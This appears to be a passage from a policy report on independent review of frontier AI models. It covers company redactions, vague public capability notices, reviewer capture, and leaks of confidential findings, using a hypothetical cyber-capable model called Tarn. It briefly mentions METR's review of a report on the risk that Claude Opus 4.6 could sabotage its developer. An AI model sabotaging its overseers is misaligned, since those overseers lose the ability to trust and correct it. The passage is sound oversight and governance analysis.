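A company could use redactions to avoid embarrassment, and one sign would be that it often asks to remove bad results but rarely asks to remove equally detailed good ones. Readers can't see this pattern, so someone with the full text has to look for it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. The panel could also publish how many redactions each company requested, how many the reviewer refused and how many appeals succeeded.

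Public summaries could become too vague to use. If the notice about Tarn said only that the model had "elevated cyber capabilities" and that the company was "strengthening its safeguards", a hospital's head of security wouldn't know whether to do anything. Identical wording about very different models would also be a warning sign. Charnock and colleagues also foresee pressure to leave out near misses because no harm resulted. Requiring every notice to state the level, success rate and test conditions makes vagueness harder, though a reviewer could still choose easy tests.

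Reviewers might soften their findings for fear of losing access. Charnock and colleagues add that close relationships with a company's staff can have the same effect. Tarn's reviewer might call a borderline result level 2, which the rule doesn't cover. A cluster of results just below level 3 would be suspicious, like the Los Angeles restaurants that score exactly 90. So would criticisms that appear in drafts but not in final reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a reviewer's pay never depend on its results, but they recognize that a reviewer may still worry about future work. Long contracts would help, and so would having someone other than the company choose the reviewer.

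Confidential findings could also leak. Signs of a leak include news stories about a model before Day 30, rivals who suddenly run the same unusual test, and attacks that use a method from the report. Reviewers are obvious targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The coordinator's warnings are harder to protect because hundreds of people read them. The coordinator could vary the wording slightly in each copy to trace a leak, and should leave out anything that would be dangerous if published.

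If news of Tarn's model leaked on Day 12, a denial would probably make things worse. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. The reviewer should publish the capability level that day and keep the methods confidential, so that the 800 hospitals without a private warning know at least as much as the attackers.
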